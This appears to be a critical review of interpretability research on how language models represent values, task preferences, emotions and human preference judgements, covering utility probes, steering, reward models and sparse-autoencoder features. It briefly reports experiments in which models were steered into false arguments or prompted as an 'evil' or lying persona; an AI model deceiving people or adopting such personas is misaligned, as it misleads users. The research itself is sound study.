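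Steering experiments also suggest that the axis represents agreement with a claim. When Lu and colleagues steered models towards the wrong answer and asked them to reason before answering, the models more often wrote false arguments for that answer. For example, one model defended the claim that "ice" comes before "house" by stating that "i" comes before "h" in the alphabet.

Part of the overlap between value and truth may come from the wording of the answers. In the letter task, the model answers "right" or "wrong", which are also words of praise and blame, and the researchers read the hidden state just before it answers. Asking whether a claim is false, so that the correct answer for a true claim is "no", would help separate the claim's truth from the sentiment of the reply. The preference direction that Gilg and colleagues fitted to a model's task choices needs a similar check with true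 and false statements.

### What the angle between two directions shows

A cosine between two directions has one exact meaning. If u and v have length one, adding αv to a hidden state moves it along u by

α (u · v) = α cos(u, v)

Liga and colleagues' moral and non-moral directions have a cosine similarity of 0.72 to 0.94, so a push along one is mostly also a push along the other.

As with perpendicular reward heads, the angle between two axes does not show how strongly their readings are correlated across texts. The judgement and truth axes gave readings with a correlation of 0.995, but the similarity between the axes was 0.64, an angle of about 50 degrees. The similarity with the valence axis was 0.56. The axes (1, 0) and (0.64, 0.77) show how this can happen. If the hidden states spread 12 times as widely along the first coordinate as along the second, and the coordinates are uncorrelated,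 the readings have a correlation of 0.995. The hidden states for a set of letter claims may differ mainly in whether the model is about to say "right" or "wrong", in which case many different axes would give nearly the same readings.

The similarity of 0.64 should also be compared with the similarity between two axes for the same task. Lu and colleagues computed the judgement axis from value statements twice, once using support/oppose answers and once using ratings of 0 to 9, and the two versions had a similarity of only 0.76. We can hardly expect axes for different tasks to match much better than that. Random directions would have a similarity close to zero, so 0.64 still indicates substantial overlap.

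The way researchers construct a direction can create overlap. Suppose that p₁ and p₂ are the average vectors for two unrelated concepts, n is the average for neutral text, and all three have length one and are at right angles. If both directions use the same neutral text, then

(p₁ − n) · (p₂ − n) = 1

Each difference has length √2, so the cosine is 1/2 even though the concepts are unrelated. If each concept instead has its own neutral text, whose vector is at right angles to all the others, the cosine is 0.

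Reblitz-Richardson found almost exactly this pattern. Six non-moral probes, for properties such as tense and grammaticality, had an average cosine similarity of 0.53 when they shared neutral text and 0.013 when each had its own. The six moral probes, each with its own neutral text, had an average of about 0.26, so the shared-text effect cannot explain their overlap.

The size of the overlap depends on the method and the texts, however. In the first layer, the moral probes' weight vectors had an average cosine of 0.22, compared with 0.41 for directions computed as differences between averages. Reblitz-Richardson also computed directions from a separate set of published moral vignettes and compared them with directions from the original sentences, using differences between averages for both. For the same foundation, the cosine between the two sets was only 0.07 to 0.21. The "care" direction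 from the original sentences was closer to the other foundations' directions from those sentences than to the "care" direction from the vignettes. With only five vignettes per foundation, noise must account for some of the mismatch, but the angle evidently reflects the dataset as well as the concept.

Angles between directions have not yet revealed a more detailed moral structure. Moral Foundations Theory separates care, fairness and liberty, which protect individuals, from loyalty, authority and sanctity, which bind groups together. The probe directions did not divide this way in any layer, and the most common pairing was care with sanctity. But there are only ten ways to split six foundations into two sets of three, so the test's smallest possible p-value was 0.10, and even a perfect match with the theory would have missed the usual threshold of 0.05.

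It is also unclear whether the moral probes overlap because of morality or emotion. Only one of the six non-moral probes concerned sentiment, so their low average cosine does not rule out emotion. Reblitz-Richardson proposes training probes on emotional but non-moral texts, each matched with its own neutral text. If these probes overlapped with the moral probes about as much as the moral probes overlap with each other, emotion would be the more likely explanation.

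## Reading a model's own choices from its hidden states

A model may not make its choices along the same direction that represents moral approval. In other studies, researchers therefore fit utilities to the model's choices and train probes to predict those utilities from its hidden states. The model's behaviour defines the ranking, so researchers don't have to label options as good or bad. But the probes can't be more meaningful than the utilities they are trained to predict.

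### The first utility probes

Mazeika and colleagues fitted utilities to the choices of 18 open and five proprietary models among 500 outcomes. Larger models chose more consistently. For the largest models, the chance that preferences among three random outcomes formed a cycle was below 1%, and a single set of utilities predicted more of their choices.

To look for utilities inside the models, the researchers recorded a hidden state for each outcome, presented on its own. They trained linear probes to predict the mean and variance of the outcome's utility from this state, then used the Thurstonian formula to turn these predictions into predicted pairwise choices. Accuracy at each model's best layer rose with model size and approached that of utilities fitted directly to the choices.

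The rise may mean that larger models represent utility more clearly, but their choices are also more consistent, which makes those choices easier to predict by any method. The shrinking gap between the probes and the fitted utilities is therefore better evidence of clearer representation than the rise is.

A probe could also close that gap by memorising, because its thousands of weights are usually enough to assign any values to 500 outcomes. High accuracy on new pairs therefore means little if the outcomes in those pairs appeared in training. Mazeika and colleagues report test accuracy, but they do not say in the main text whether the test outcomes were new. They also compare the probes there only with the fitted utilities, not with a text encoder, so the probes might score well just by recognising what each outcome is about.

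Details like these can greatly change a result, as Kirin found with probes for human preferences. The first version of the study reported that a linear probe picked the reply a person preferred in 84.5% of pairs, and a small nonlinear network did so in 95.2%. When Kirin remeasured both with better controls, on the same model and data, the figures fell to about 61% and 65%.

### How stable the fitted utilities are

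*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* tests whether a single ranking plus random noise can explain the choices of seven open models. Suppose that i usually beats j, and j usually beats k. If the noise affects every item in the same way, then

P(i over k) ≥ max(P(i over j), P(j over k))

If i beats j 80% of the time and j beats k 70% of the time, i has to beat k at least 80% of the time. In nearly all model-task combinations, the violations of this rule were too large for sampling noise to explain. Holding the wording and order of the options constant did not remove them. In one dilemma about a runaway car, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

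The rule does not apply to the utilities of Mazeika and colleagues, because they give each outcome its own variance. Suppose A, B and C have mean utilities of 2, 1 and 0, with standard deviations of 0.5, 0.5 and 4. A then beats B 92% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, but A beats C only 69% of the time because C's utility varies so much. Still, no set of variances can produce a cycle like the one with the athlete, since the outcome with the higher mean always wins more than half the time.

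The extra orderings need not be different sets of values, though *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* interprets them as different perspectives within one model. Explaining the answers of Ai2's OLMo 3 7B about which US city has more people took the equivalent of 4.9 orderings, even though that question has a correct answer. Only one ordering was needed to explain the answers of Google's Gemma 4 31B to the moral dilemmas. The highest counts are uncertain because the method became less reliable on artificial data with five orderings.

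Utilities can also depend on what the model is doing when it chooses. Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities they measured stayed stable when questions were translated, rephrased or combined with unrelated text. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) made a larger change in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, asking five models to choose between outcomes either in a bare question or while writing a news article, a school essay, a Reddit post or a video script. The broad order of 50 outcomes stayed the same, but rankings within a category varied substantially. Exchange rates, which measure how much of one good a model treats as worth a unit of another, shifted by a median factor of 2.47.

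The formula for exchange rates explains how they can move so much while the broad ranking holds. Mazeika and colleagues describe the utility of N units of a good X by a curve of the form a ln N + b. If X and Y have the same a, quantities of the two are worth the same when

N_X / N_Y = e^((b_Y − b_X) / a)

The exchange rate depends exponentially on the gap in utility, so a shift of only 0.9a changes the rate by a factor of 2.47. In one of their best-known findings, Mazeika and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade roughly 10 American lives for one Japanese life. A shift of the median size would change the 10 to about 4 or 25, depending on its direction.

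Some of these contexts also change whose opinion the model is expressing. The video script, for example, makes it speak as the user. But when Trhlik and colleagues had the same models rank 15 countries, all five favoured the Global North more in the bare question than on average across contexts, so the bare question is not a neutral average.

*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem with models' estimates of what other people want. The difference between what a person would pay for each of two items should equal the payment that makes them indifferent to swapping one for the other. The models' answers did not fit any single utility function.

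### Probing reports of happiness

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* (2026), by Ren, Li and colleagues, applies the same method to conversations instead of hypothetical outcomes. Williams (2026) describes the procedure in *Do bots feel bad?*, a philosophical assessment of this research. The researchers showed a model two transcripts, formatted as if it had taken part in both, and asked which one "made you more happy / less sad". They then fitted utilities to the answers of 56 models.

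The researchers also estimated a zero point that separates good experiences from bad ones. The Center for AI Safety gives average scores of +2.30 for positive personal reflection, +0.70 for coding, −0.33 for tedious tasks and −1.63 for attempts to make a model break its rules.

Linear probes on the hidden states of twelve open models predicted 82.9% of the comparisons, close to the 84.6% that the fitted utilities predicted. Williams, Ren and colleagues take this to show that the measured utility is "not merely an artifact of output text". That inference is weak, because a model computes every answer from its hidden states, including any answer that merely follows convention.

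The probes may also have learned to recognise kinds of conversation. If coding sessions nearly always rank above attempts to break the rules, a probe that tells these two apart will get most such pairs right without representing happiness. Happiness ratings of single conversations, on a scale from 1 to 7, agreed only moderately with the comparisons, with an average correlation of 0.47 across 42 models (22% of the variance).

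### Choices among 6,000 tasks

Gilg and colleagues included several of the missing controls when they studied Google's Gemma-3-27B and Alibaba's Qwen-3.5-122B. The models chose between pairs of tasks drawn from a set of 6,000, which included real requests to chatbots, simple instructions, mathematics problems, harmful requests and prompts that set values against each other. They used 4,000 tasks to train a linear probe and 1,000 to decide how strongly to penalise large weights. They tested the probe on the remaining 1,000, using utilities from a separate set of choices, so it could not benefit from memorising tasks.

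On Gemma, the correlation between predicted and fitted utilities was 0.867 for new tasks. The researchers also trained the probe on 13 of the 14 topics and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each topic. The correlation fell to 0.834, so the probe still accounted for about 70% of the variance. For Qwen, the two correlations were 0.943 and 0.872.

Noise in the utilities probably explains little of the shortfall. An earlier post on the project, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, reports a correlation of 0.94 between the original utilities and those from three repeated runs. If both sets are equally noisy, a perfect probe would correlate with either one at √0.94, or about 0.97.

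As a baseline, Gilg and colleagues trained another probe to predict the same utilities from the text encoder Qwen3-Embedding-8B's embeddings of the tasks. The probes on both chat models did better, and their lead was larger on unseen topics. So the hidden states contain information about the utilities that a linear probe cannot get from the encoder's embeddings. But that information might only describe the tasks, since a much larger model can represent their content in more detail. The researchers also accept that the encoder's embeddings may contain some evaluative information, which would make the baseline stricter.

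The direction depends on the choice of tasks. When Gilg and colleagues removed one of the five task sources and refitted everything, the new utilities for the remaining tasks correlated with the old ones at 0.931 to 0.990, but the cosine between the new and old directions ranged from 0.959 down to 0.705 (an angle of about 45 degrees). Several perpendicular directions also predicted the utilities, so they claim only that a preference direction exists, not that it is unique.

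### Changing the preference but not the task

A stronger test is to keep the task the same and change the model's preference for it. When the prompt included an instruction such as "you adore cheese" or its opposite, changes in the probe's scores for tasks on the targeted subjects correlated at about 0.95 with changes in the model's choices. The correlation was still 0.88 when the prompt gave the model conflicting tastes that applied to the same task, such as a mathematics problem about cheese for a model told that it loves cheese but finds mathematics tedious.

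In another test, the researchers changed one sentence in a ten-sentence biography so that the character either loved or hated a subject. They then compared the probe's scores for 50 tasks under the two versions. The task about that subject gained the most in 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma and 26 of 28 on Qwen. These tests control for the content of the task but not of the whole prompt, so a probe that responded to a positive word near "cheese" might also do well.

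The test with an "evil" persona addresses this by giving the text encoder the same conversations. Gilg and colleagues took 500 harmful requests and wrote a harmless counterpart to each on the same topic. They supplied a reply that carried out each request, then read the hidden state at the end of the reply. For Gemma, the table shows the average score for harmful conversations minus the average for harmless ones.

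| Probe | Default assistant | Evil persona | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma's hidden states | −4.52 | +1.15 | +5.67 |
| Text encoder | −3.23 | −1.01 | +2.22 |

Under the evil persona, the preference probe ranked the harmful conversations higher, but the encoder probe did not. This is the study's best evidence that the direction reflects what the current character prefers and not only what the text describes. Another persona, a chatbot that believes it has inner experiences, narrowed the gap between harmful and harmless conversations but did not reverse it, so a persona prompt alone is not enough to cause the reversal.

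However, the encoder's score moved the same way, by about 40% as much, so wording may explain part of the change. The clear reversal also occurred only in Gemma, and only at the end of the reply. The gap shrank towards zero but did not change sign at the end of the user's request in Gemma, or at either position in Qwen.

The direction also separated true statements from false ones, although the researchers had not trained it to. The average scores of the two groups differed by about 1.9 standard deviations in Gemma and 1.27 in Qwen. The researchers used only statements that both models had judged correctly three times out of three, so this result alone doesn't show whether the direction represents truth or the model's agreement. When they told Gemma to act as a compulsive liar, the difference reversed from +1.9 to −1.84. The direction therefore does not simply represent truth, since the facts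 had not changed. But the encoder's scores also reversed under an instruction to lie, so the wording of the prompt could explain the reversal in Gemma.

The default assistant's probe seems to have learned more than what the assistant likes, because it also partly predicted the utilities of an evil persona. Those utilities had a correlation of −0.146 with the assistant's, but a correlation of +0.243 with the probe's predictions. For every pair of the seven personas, a probe trained on one predicted the other's utilities with a positive correlation, which was always higher than the correlation between the two personas' utilities. However, the assistant's probe explained only 6% of the variance in the evil persona's utilities, and probes failed to transfer in either direction between the default assistant and a version of Qwen that the researchers had fine-tuned to be sadistic.

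### Moving the choice

Gilg and colleagues tested whether Gemma uses the direction by adding it to the hidden states for one task's words and subtracting it from those for the other's. They did this in layer 23, on 150 pairs of tasks in both orders. As the strength went from −0.06 to +0.06 times the average length of a hidden state, the chance that Gemma chose the task the direction was added to rose from about 0.01 to 0.99. These two figures are the same result, because changing the sign of the strength only swaps the roles of the two tasks. A random direction of the same strength had no effect.

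When the researchers steered only one of two harmless tasks downward, the model reliably chose the other. Steering that task upward made the model only slightly more likely to choose it. They suggest that the model already values most ordinary tasks highly, leaving little room for an increase.

The direction also controlled choices under the other personas. On average, the chance of choosing the steered task went from about 0.05 to 0.95. Even the evil persona chose a harmless task over a harmful one when the researchers steered toward the harmless task. If the direction represented obedience to the persona prompt, steering toward either task should have made the evil persona more likely to choose the harmful one.

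Steering worked best in layer 23, but the probe generalised best in layer 32, so a ranking may be easiest to read after it has already affected the choice. Qwen's utilities were easier to predict than Gemma's, yet similar steering did not change its choices by a comparable amount. This does not prove that Qwen doesn't use the direction, because Qwen sends each token through a selection of specialised subnetworks, which may make it respond differently to steering in one layer.

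### Emotion vectors and preferences

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, found directions without using any choices. They had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 stories about a character feeling each of 171 emotions. To get an emotion vector for each emotion, they averaged the model's hidden states over that emotion's stories and subtracted the average across emotions. They also removed the main directions in which emotionally neutral text varies, to reduce unrelated variation.

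The researchers then asked the model to choose between 64 activities, presenting every pair in both orders. They calculated Elo scores from the answers to these 64 × 63 = 4,032 questions. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2,465, formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. The gap of 791 between the last two implies odds of about 95 to 1 that the model would choose formatting data over helping with the fraud.

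In separate prompts, the researchers asked how the model would feel about each activity and measured the emotion vectors on the words that described it. Across the 64 activities, the "blissful" vector's activation correlated with Elo at 0.71, and the "hostile" vector's at −0.74. These correlations are too strong to be explained by picking out strong examples from 171 vectors, since chance would typically produce a maximum of around 0.35 with 64 independent activities.

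But the activities came from eight categories, including "Helpful", "Neutral" and "Unsafe", so a vector that only distinguished the categories could still do well. Correlations within each category would show whether the vectors also capture finer preferences.

In the steering test, the researchers added an emotion vector to the words for half the activities and left the other half unchanged. The "blissful" vector raised the Elo scores of the steered activities by 212 on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. If two activities started with equal scores and only one score changed by these amounts, the model's chance of choosing that activity would rise from 50% to 77% with the "blissful" vector or fall to 15% with the "hostile" one.

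Across 35 emotion vectors, the correlation between how well a vector predicted Elo and how much steering with it changed Elo was 0.85. This is a more demanding test than comparing one successful direction with a random one, because weaker predictors should also have weaker effects. But the vectors do not provide 35 separate confirmations, because their predictions and steering effects would still be correlated if every vector worked only through its overlap with one axis of pleasantness. Williams notes that the main axis of variation among the vectors had a correlation of 0.81 with people's ratings of how pleasant the emotions are. The experiment used a finished model, so it does not show when in training pleasantness began to guide choice.

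Emotion vectors seem to change a model's choices less efficiently than a direction fitted to those choices. Sofroniew and colleagues used a strength of 0.5 across several layers, while Gilg and colleagues reversed choices almost completely with a strength of 0.06 in one layer. But the models and tests differ, and Gilg and colleagues pushed the two options in opposite directions.

### Choosing, valuing and feeling

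Williams examines whether these models have "functional valence", which is a stronger claim than that they represent what they value. Valenced states feel pleasant or unpleasant, and a functionally valenced state plays the same causal role whether or not anything feels it. Williams agrees that the internal states in these studies influence behaviour, but argues that important parts of this causal role are untested and that the experiments do not adequately separate valence from preference, value judgement, role play or the attribution of feelings to someone.

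Sofroniew and colleagues found that a model uses the same emotion vectors for its own character, the user and characters in stories. The "hostile" vector may therefore respond to fraud because fraud is a hostile act, without representing the assistant's attitude to it. Similarly, when a model says which conversation made it happier, it may be predicting what a helpful assistant would say.

Gilg and colleagues make a more limited claim, that the preference direction is evaluative and not just descriptive. They do not infer that the model feels anything, so most of Williams's doubts don't undermine their result. Role play still affects how to interpret the result, because the preferences that the direction tracks change with the persona.

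Word order is a useful comparison because a model that follows the English convention of writing "bread and butter" or "men and women" does not value the usual order. In *Behavioral and Representational Evidence of Binomial Ordering Preferences in Large Language Models*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied 75 such pairs of concepts in eight languages. They used web text to estimate p, the share of cases in which each pair appears in its more common order. The strength of the convention is p − ½, which is 0 if both orders are equally common and nearly ½ if one order is almost universal.

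A linear probe on the small model Qwen3-4B predicted this strength for concept pairs it had not been trained on, with a rank correlation of 0.576. A version that used only about 12 of the hidden state's 2,560 coordinates reached 0.522. Steering along the direction also changed how likely the model was to use each order. So even a preference that is only a habit can be linearly readable and, to some extent, steerable.

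The comparison weakens the evidence from probes more than the evidence from steering. In the word-order study, strong positive steering mostly made the model's preferences less extreme, and for "men and women" negative steering did too. Any disturbance might have that effect. By contrast, Gilg and colleagues could steer Gemma to choose either task, and steering in a random direction did nothing. The word-order probe also predicted how strong a convention was but not which order came first.

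If fitted utilities represent values in a fuller sense, they should affect more than the choices used to fit them. Zhou and Ackerman tested this with seven models in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026). The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. The researchers then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, and told them what a sponsor would fund if they won. One prompt promised an outcome from the top third of the model's own ranking, and the other promised one from the bottom third. A panel of language models judged the results without seeing the promised outcome. The table gives the share of decided comparisons won by the version written for the top-third outcome.

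| Comparison | Win rate |
|---|---|
| High-utility outcome against low-utility outcome | 51.2% |
| Added plea for effort against no plea | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

The promised outcomes made no detectable difference to the quality of the model's work. Other cues did, so the tasks and judges were sensitive enough to show a difference. The low rate for harmful outcomes suggests that consequences can affect quality, but perhaps only when they involve something the model was trained to avoid. The result counts against treating fitted utilities as general motives, but it does not show that the rankings are meaningless, since a conscientious writer might do equally good work for two charities and still prefer one.

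*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) is more optimistic that researchers can study welfare-like states in models. Its proposed tests include whether several measures agree and whether a state predicts behaviour outside the setting that produced it. Zhou and Ackerman ran a test of the second kind on utilities, and the utilities failed. But they note that earlier work found that models' donation advice matched their preferences, so the failure may not extend to every kind of behaviour. They did not examine hidden states. A useful follow-up would measure the preference direction while a model reads about the promised outcome, then check whether it stays active as the model writes.

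### Distances between options

These probing and steering results concern directions, so they leave untested the claim that options with similar utilities lie close together. A direct test would take many pairs of tasks and compare the difference in utility with the distance between the hidden states:

|μ_i − μ_j| against ‖h_i − h_j‖

The probes' accuracy does not show whether differences in ranking would track distances between hidden states. A probe can accurately read a ranking that occupies just one of k independent dimensions with equal variance, but squared differences in that ranking would have a correlation of only 1/√k with squared distances.

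A strong correlation would also be hard to interpret. In *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, the model strongly preferred mathematics and fiction and avoided harmful requests. Mathematics problems probably lie close together because of their subject, and they also have similar utilities. Distance could then predict utility even if preference did not influence where the tasks lie. Comparing tasks within a single topic would remove much of this effect. Repeating the comparison under the evil persona would show whether the distances change when the preferences do.

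## What reward models and judges encode about human preferences

A language model's hidden states can also contain information about what people prefer. Developers use this information when they train reward models and when they use an ordinary chatbot as a judge, asking it which of two texts is better. A judge's written answer may not reflect all the relevant information in its hidden states.

### Human judgements in ordinary models

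Maiya, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes*, compared models' written verdicts with those of linear probes, using models of 0.5 to 123 billion parameters. They showed a model two texts, asked which was better, and supplied the answer themselves, once as "Choice 1" and once as "Choice 2". They recorded the hidden states φ₁ and φ₂ at the final token of the two versions.

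Both versions contain the same texts, so the difference φ₁ − φ₂ cancels most of what is unrelated to the answer. To also remove the difference between the tokens "1" and "2", the researchers first subtract the average state for each answer. They expect the largest remaining difference to be whether the answer fits the model's own judgement.

The supervised probe finds the weights w for which σ(w · (φ₁ − φ₂)) best predicts people's choices. The unsupervised probe instead uses the first principal component of the differences φ₁ − φ₂. It needs labels only to determine which end of the component favours Choice 1.

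On MT-Bench, where human judges agreed with each other 80% of the time, both probes reached an F1 score of about 0.8 against the majority verdict. (F1 combines false alarms and missed cases into one score, with a maximum of 1.) On six datasets covering text quality and common sense, the unsupervised probe beat prompting for every model except the smallest, and a probe on a small model almost always beat prompting a much larger one from the same family. Supervised probes trained on 5,000 labelled examples did better still, outperforming Gemma 2 models fine-tuned on the same number of examples.

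Each hidden state in these results reflects two texts and a proposed verdict, so the direction the probe finds indicates whether the verdict is right, not where good texts lie in the space. Because the model processes each pair separately, the probe's preferences can form cycles, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A. A probe that scores each item on its own can't produce these. The models had already been through instruction training and usually preference training, so the probes may partly detect what that training added.

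Other researchers use probes to rate one response at a time. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reads the hidden state at the point where a judge would write its rating. *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) trains probes on small models to predict the scores of a stronger AI judge. Those probes often come close to the judge's scores, but they also learn its biases, so matching the judge doesn't necessarily mean agreeing with people.

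*JudgeBreak*, a 2026 benchmark, covers the widest range of human preferences, with 95 settings that include creative writing, summaries, safety and ten languages. Probes on Alibaba's Qwen3-32B picked the preferred text in 78.1% of pairs on average, compared with 70.1% for the best reward model or GPT-5.4 judge. But the probes won only 43 of the 95 settings, so their higher average is due in large part to big wins in some settings, such as academic reviews and advertising copy, where they scored 85% against 57%. A GPT-5.4 judge with an automatically optimised prompt narrowed the gap on some tasks. Where annotators disagreed, every method levelled off near chance, at about 57%.

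The largest gap was on creative writing rated by experts, where probes were right 96% of the time and reward models only 11% to 15%. The reward models could distinguish the better texts from the worse ones but ranked them the wrong way round, since reversing every answer of a model that is 11% accurate on a two-way choice would make it 89% accurate. This happened on all 14 criteria, so one broad difference between the texts, such as plain versus ornate prose, might account for the results on all of them. Unlike a finished reward model, a probe is trained on the experts' labels, so it can learn which kind of text they prefer.

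### Labelling new pairs with a trained direction

*Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (Galatolo and Beloucif, 2026) uses "label propagation" for a method that relies on a direction. The term usually means passing a label from one item to its nearest neighbours, which would work for preferences if people tended to feel the same way about nearby responses.

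They start with up to 500 labelled pairs and record the hidden state h at the end of each response. A linear probe learns to give preferred responses high values and rejected ones low values:

f(h) = σ(w · h + b)

For each of up to 50,000 new pairs, they label the response with the higher f as the preferred one, without using either response's neighbours. They then train a language model on these labels.

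Their measurements suggest that a response's neighbours would be a poor guide to whether it was preferred. The preferred and rejected responses formed two clouds that mostly overlapped, although their centroids (average positions) differed. When the researchers averaged hidden states over the prompt as well as the response, they could no longer tell the clouds apart. This makes sense because both responses in a pair share a prompt, and topic can easily affect the distances more than quality does.

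The distance between centroids was also a poor predictor of how accurately probes could detect the preference. On standard datasets, the centroids were up to 40% further apart in models with instruction and preference training, but probe accuracy was mostly similar to that of models without it. On PRISM, a dataset of preferences from culturally diverse people, the same kind of training reduced or erased the distance.

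Galatolo and Beloucif describe the separation as very substantial because Cohen's d, the distance between two averages in units of the spread within each group, was between 2.63 and 3.75. If the groups formed two bell curves of equal width along a single line, a cut-off halfway between them would classify 91% to 97% of responses correctly (Φ(d/2)). The probes were only about 60% accurate on HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences between chatbot replies, and just over 75% accurate on another dataset, Nectar.

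The two results are compatible because the researchers computed d over the whole space, where many small gaps, even chance ones, can add up to a long distance. If each of k coordinates has variance 1, the centroids of two random groups of n responses will be about √(2k/n) apart, or 2.9 for 1,024 coordinates and 250 responses per group. The probes' accuracy on held-out data is better evidence that the hidden states contain preferences. The 60% accuracy on HH-RLHF is also better than it looks, since human annotators agree on only about 63% of those pairs.

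The probe's labels were useful when labelled data were scarce. Galatolo and Beloucif compared training directly on 500 labelled pairs with using those pairs and the probe to label a larger training set. On HH-RLHF, an AI judge preferred the replies produced after training on the larger set for four of five models. For the largest model, Qwen 3 14B, the version trained on the larger set won 47.0% of comparisons and lost 28.6%. Direct training matched the probe-based method once it had somewhere between 1,000 and 2,500 labels.

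Asking a model for its preference can still work better than using a probe. When prompted to label Nectar, Qwen 3 14B was right 89.9% of the time, while the probe on the much smaller Qwen 3 0.6B reached 75.3%. On HH-RLHF, however, none of the five prompted models did clearly better than chance.

### The size of a preference

A comparison records which response people preferred but not by how much. Feng, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *LEGEND*, estimate the missing amount for safety. They give a version of Llama 2 a set of harmful questions and collect a harmful answer to each, along with a harmless one from a template such as "I cannot answer that". The average hidden state for the harmless answers minus the average for the harmful ones gives a safety direction, which they scale to a unit vector v. The margin between any two responses is then

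m = v · (h_safe − h_harmful)

This is a distance, but only along v, so two responses that are far apart can still have a small margin.

Feng and colleagues sort the margins into ten equally large groups, assign them values from 0.1 to 1, and add these values to the reward model's loss:

loss = −log σ(r(safe) − r(harmful) − m)

If the safe response scores 1 point higher, the loss is 0.31 with a margin of 0 and 0.69 with a margin of 1. Training therefore pushes the scores further apart when the difference in safety is large.

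On two safety datasets, the margins raised the accuracy of four reward models by an average of 2.05 and 2.34 percentage points. When the researchers used the full difference between hidden states, which mixes safety with other features, instead of projecting it onto the safety direction, accuracy fell in most cases. For the small model Pythia-1.4B, it fell by 3.99 points to about 55.6%, below the 57.9% it achieved without margins.

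The exact distances along v seem to matter less than their rough order. Using the raw margins instead of the ten groups lowered accuracy by at least 1.42 points.

The direction may also represent refusal more than safety, because the harmless examples used to find it came from refusal templates. Reward models trained with margins sometimes picked harmless but irrelevant replies when choosing the best of 32 or 64. A refusal direction could encourage this, since a refusal need not address the question either.

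### Distance to a centroid

A reward model's score is a single number, which does not show which qualities of a reply produced it. In *Probing Preference Representations*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduce MRMBench, a benchmark that tests for six of these qualities: harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. For each quality, they leave the reward model unchanged and train a linear classifier on its final hidden states, using about 10,000 to 15,000 labelled responses. The easy version of the benchmark has two labels, such as "harmful" and "harmless", and the hard version has three.

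The Llama 3.1 8B version of the General Preference Model averaged 79.6% on the easy tasks and 67.0% on the hard ones, compared with 75.2% and 62.0% for a baseline using the same Llama model. The gap was widest for harmlessness, where the General Preference Model scored 90.9% on the easy version and the baseline scored 80.4%.

Some of the other high scores may reflect how common one label is rather than what the models encode. On the easy version, five reward models have an accuracy of exactly 90.9% for complexity, and three have exactly 82.2% for verbosity. Different networks are unlikely to match this closely unless their classifiers give nearly every response the same label.

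Huo and colleagues also use distance to explain individual scores. They group labelled responses by quality and label, then use k-means clustering to find a centroid c for each group. For a new response with hidden state h, they calculate

distance = ‖h − c‖

For example, they take a short distance to the harmlessness centroids as a sign that the score relies on harmlessness. As they expected, a response to "How to make a pipe bomb?" was close to these centroids.

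A response can resemble others in a group without the shared quality affecting its score. The score depends only on the hidden state's position along the reward head's weight vector, while the distance to the group's centroid depends on every coordinate.

The choice of data adds another problem, because the harmlessness labels come from one dataset and the labels for the other five qualities all come from another. However we divide a set of responses into groups, the average of the group centroids, weighted by group size, equals the mean of the whole set. The centroids for each of the five qualities must therefore surround nearly the same point, except for differences in which responses the researchers selected for each task. The pipe-bomb response may be close to the harmlessness centroids simply because the harmlessness dataset contains more questions like it.

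Some responses were far from every centroid. Huo and colleagues suggest that these responses' scores depend on unknown preferences or that the responses are hard for the reward model to score. To test whether such scores are less reliable, they used a reward model to train a chatbot and left out of the training update any response more than 140 from its nearest centroid. This chatbot had a win rate of 62.5%, compared with 57.3% when they kept every response and 54.3% when they discarded the same number at random. Distance therefore seems useful for spotting responses unlike those the researchers had labelled, whose scores deserve less trust, but it does not show whether those scores are too high or too low.

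### Splitting a score into features

Six qualities may miss much of what a reward model responds to. Sparse autoencoders offer thousands of features to examine, and researchers don't have to choose them in advance. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, build the features into the reward model itself, in a design called SARM. They cut off a Llama 3 model at its middle layer and convert the last token's hidden state into a long list of feature activations, nearly all of them zero. The score is

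r = z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + … + z_M w_M

where z is a feature's activation and w is its learned weight. GPT-4o then writes a description of each feature from texts that activate it.

For example, advice to delete the logs of a hack activates feature 17289, "harmful actions and advice", which has a weight of −0.000877. Suppose its activation is 200, and the technical content also activates feature 58353, "calculations and programming", at 100. That feature's weight is +0.000801. The two features then contribute −0.175 and +0.080 to the score, for a total of −0.095. (The activations are made up, but the weights are real.)

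This sum is exact, but the feature descriptions may be wrong. Two of the three published examples for feature 58353 end with the boxed final answer to a mathematics problem. The feature might therefore respond to any solution that looks complete, and if so, a wrong boxed answer would get the same bonus as a right one. The examples for another positive feature, described as "ethical considerations", include a sentence inviting the user to ask more questions, which is only a polite way to end a reply.

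SARM scored 73.6% on RewardBench 2, compared with 68.4% when the researchers replaced its pretrained autoencoder with a randomly initialised layer of the same size. The largest gain, from 64.9% to 79.6%, was on questions with several equally good answers, which a reward model should score alike. The pretrained features evidently help, but this comparison does not test whether GPT-4o describes them correctly.

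Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, look for features in an existing type of reward model, which they trained on safety data. If a feature's total activation is a on preferred responses and b on rejected ones, its contrast score is

s = (a − b) / (a + b + C)

The constant C stops rarely active features from getting extreme scores. Feature 1472 ranked first of 16,384 with a score of 0.59, so it was at least 3.9 times as active on preferred responses as on rejected ones. The preferred responses were usually the safer ones, yet GPT-4o described the feature as capturing content that engages in or promotes harmful, explicit or discriminatory material.

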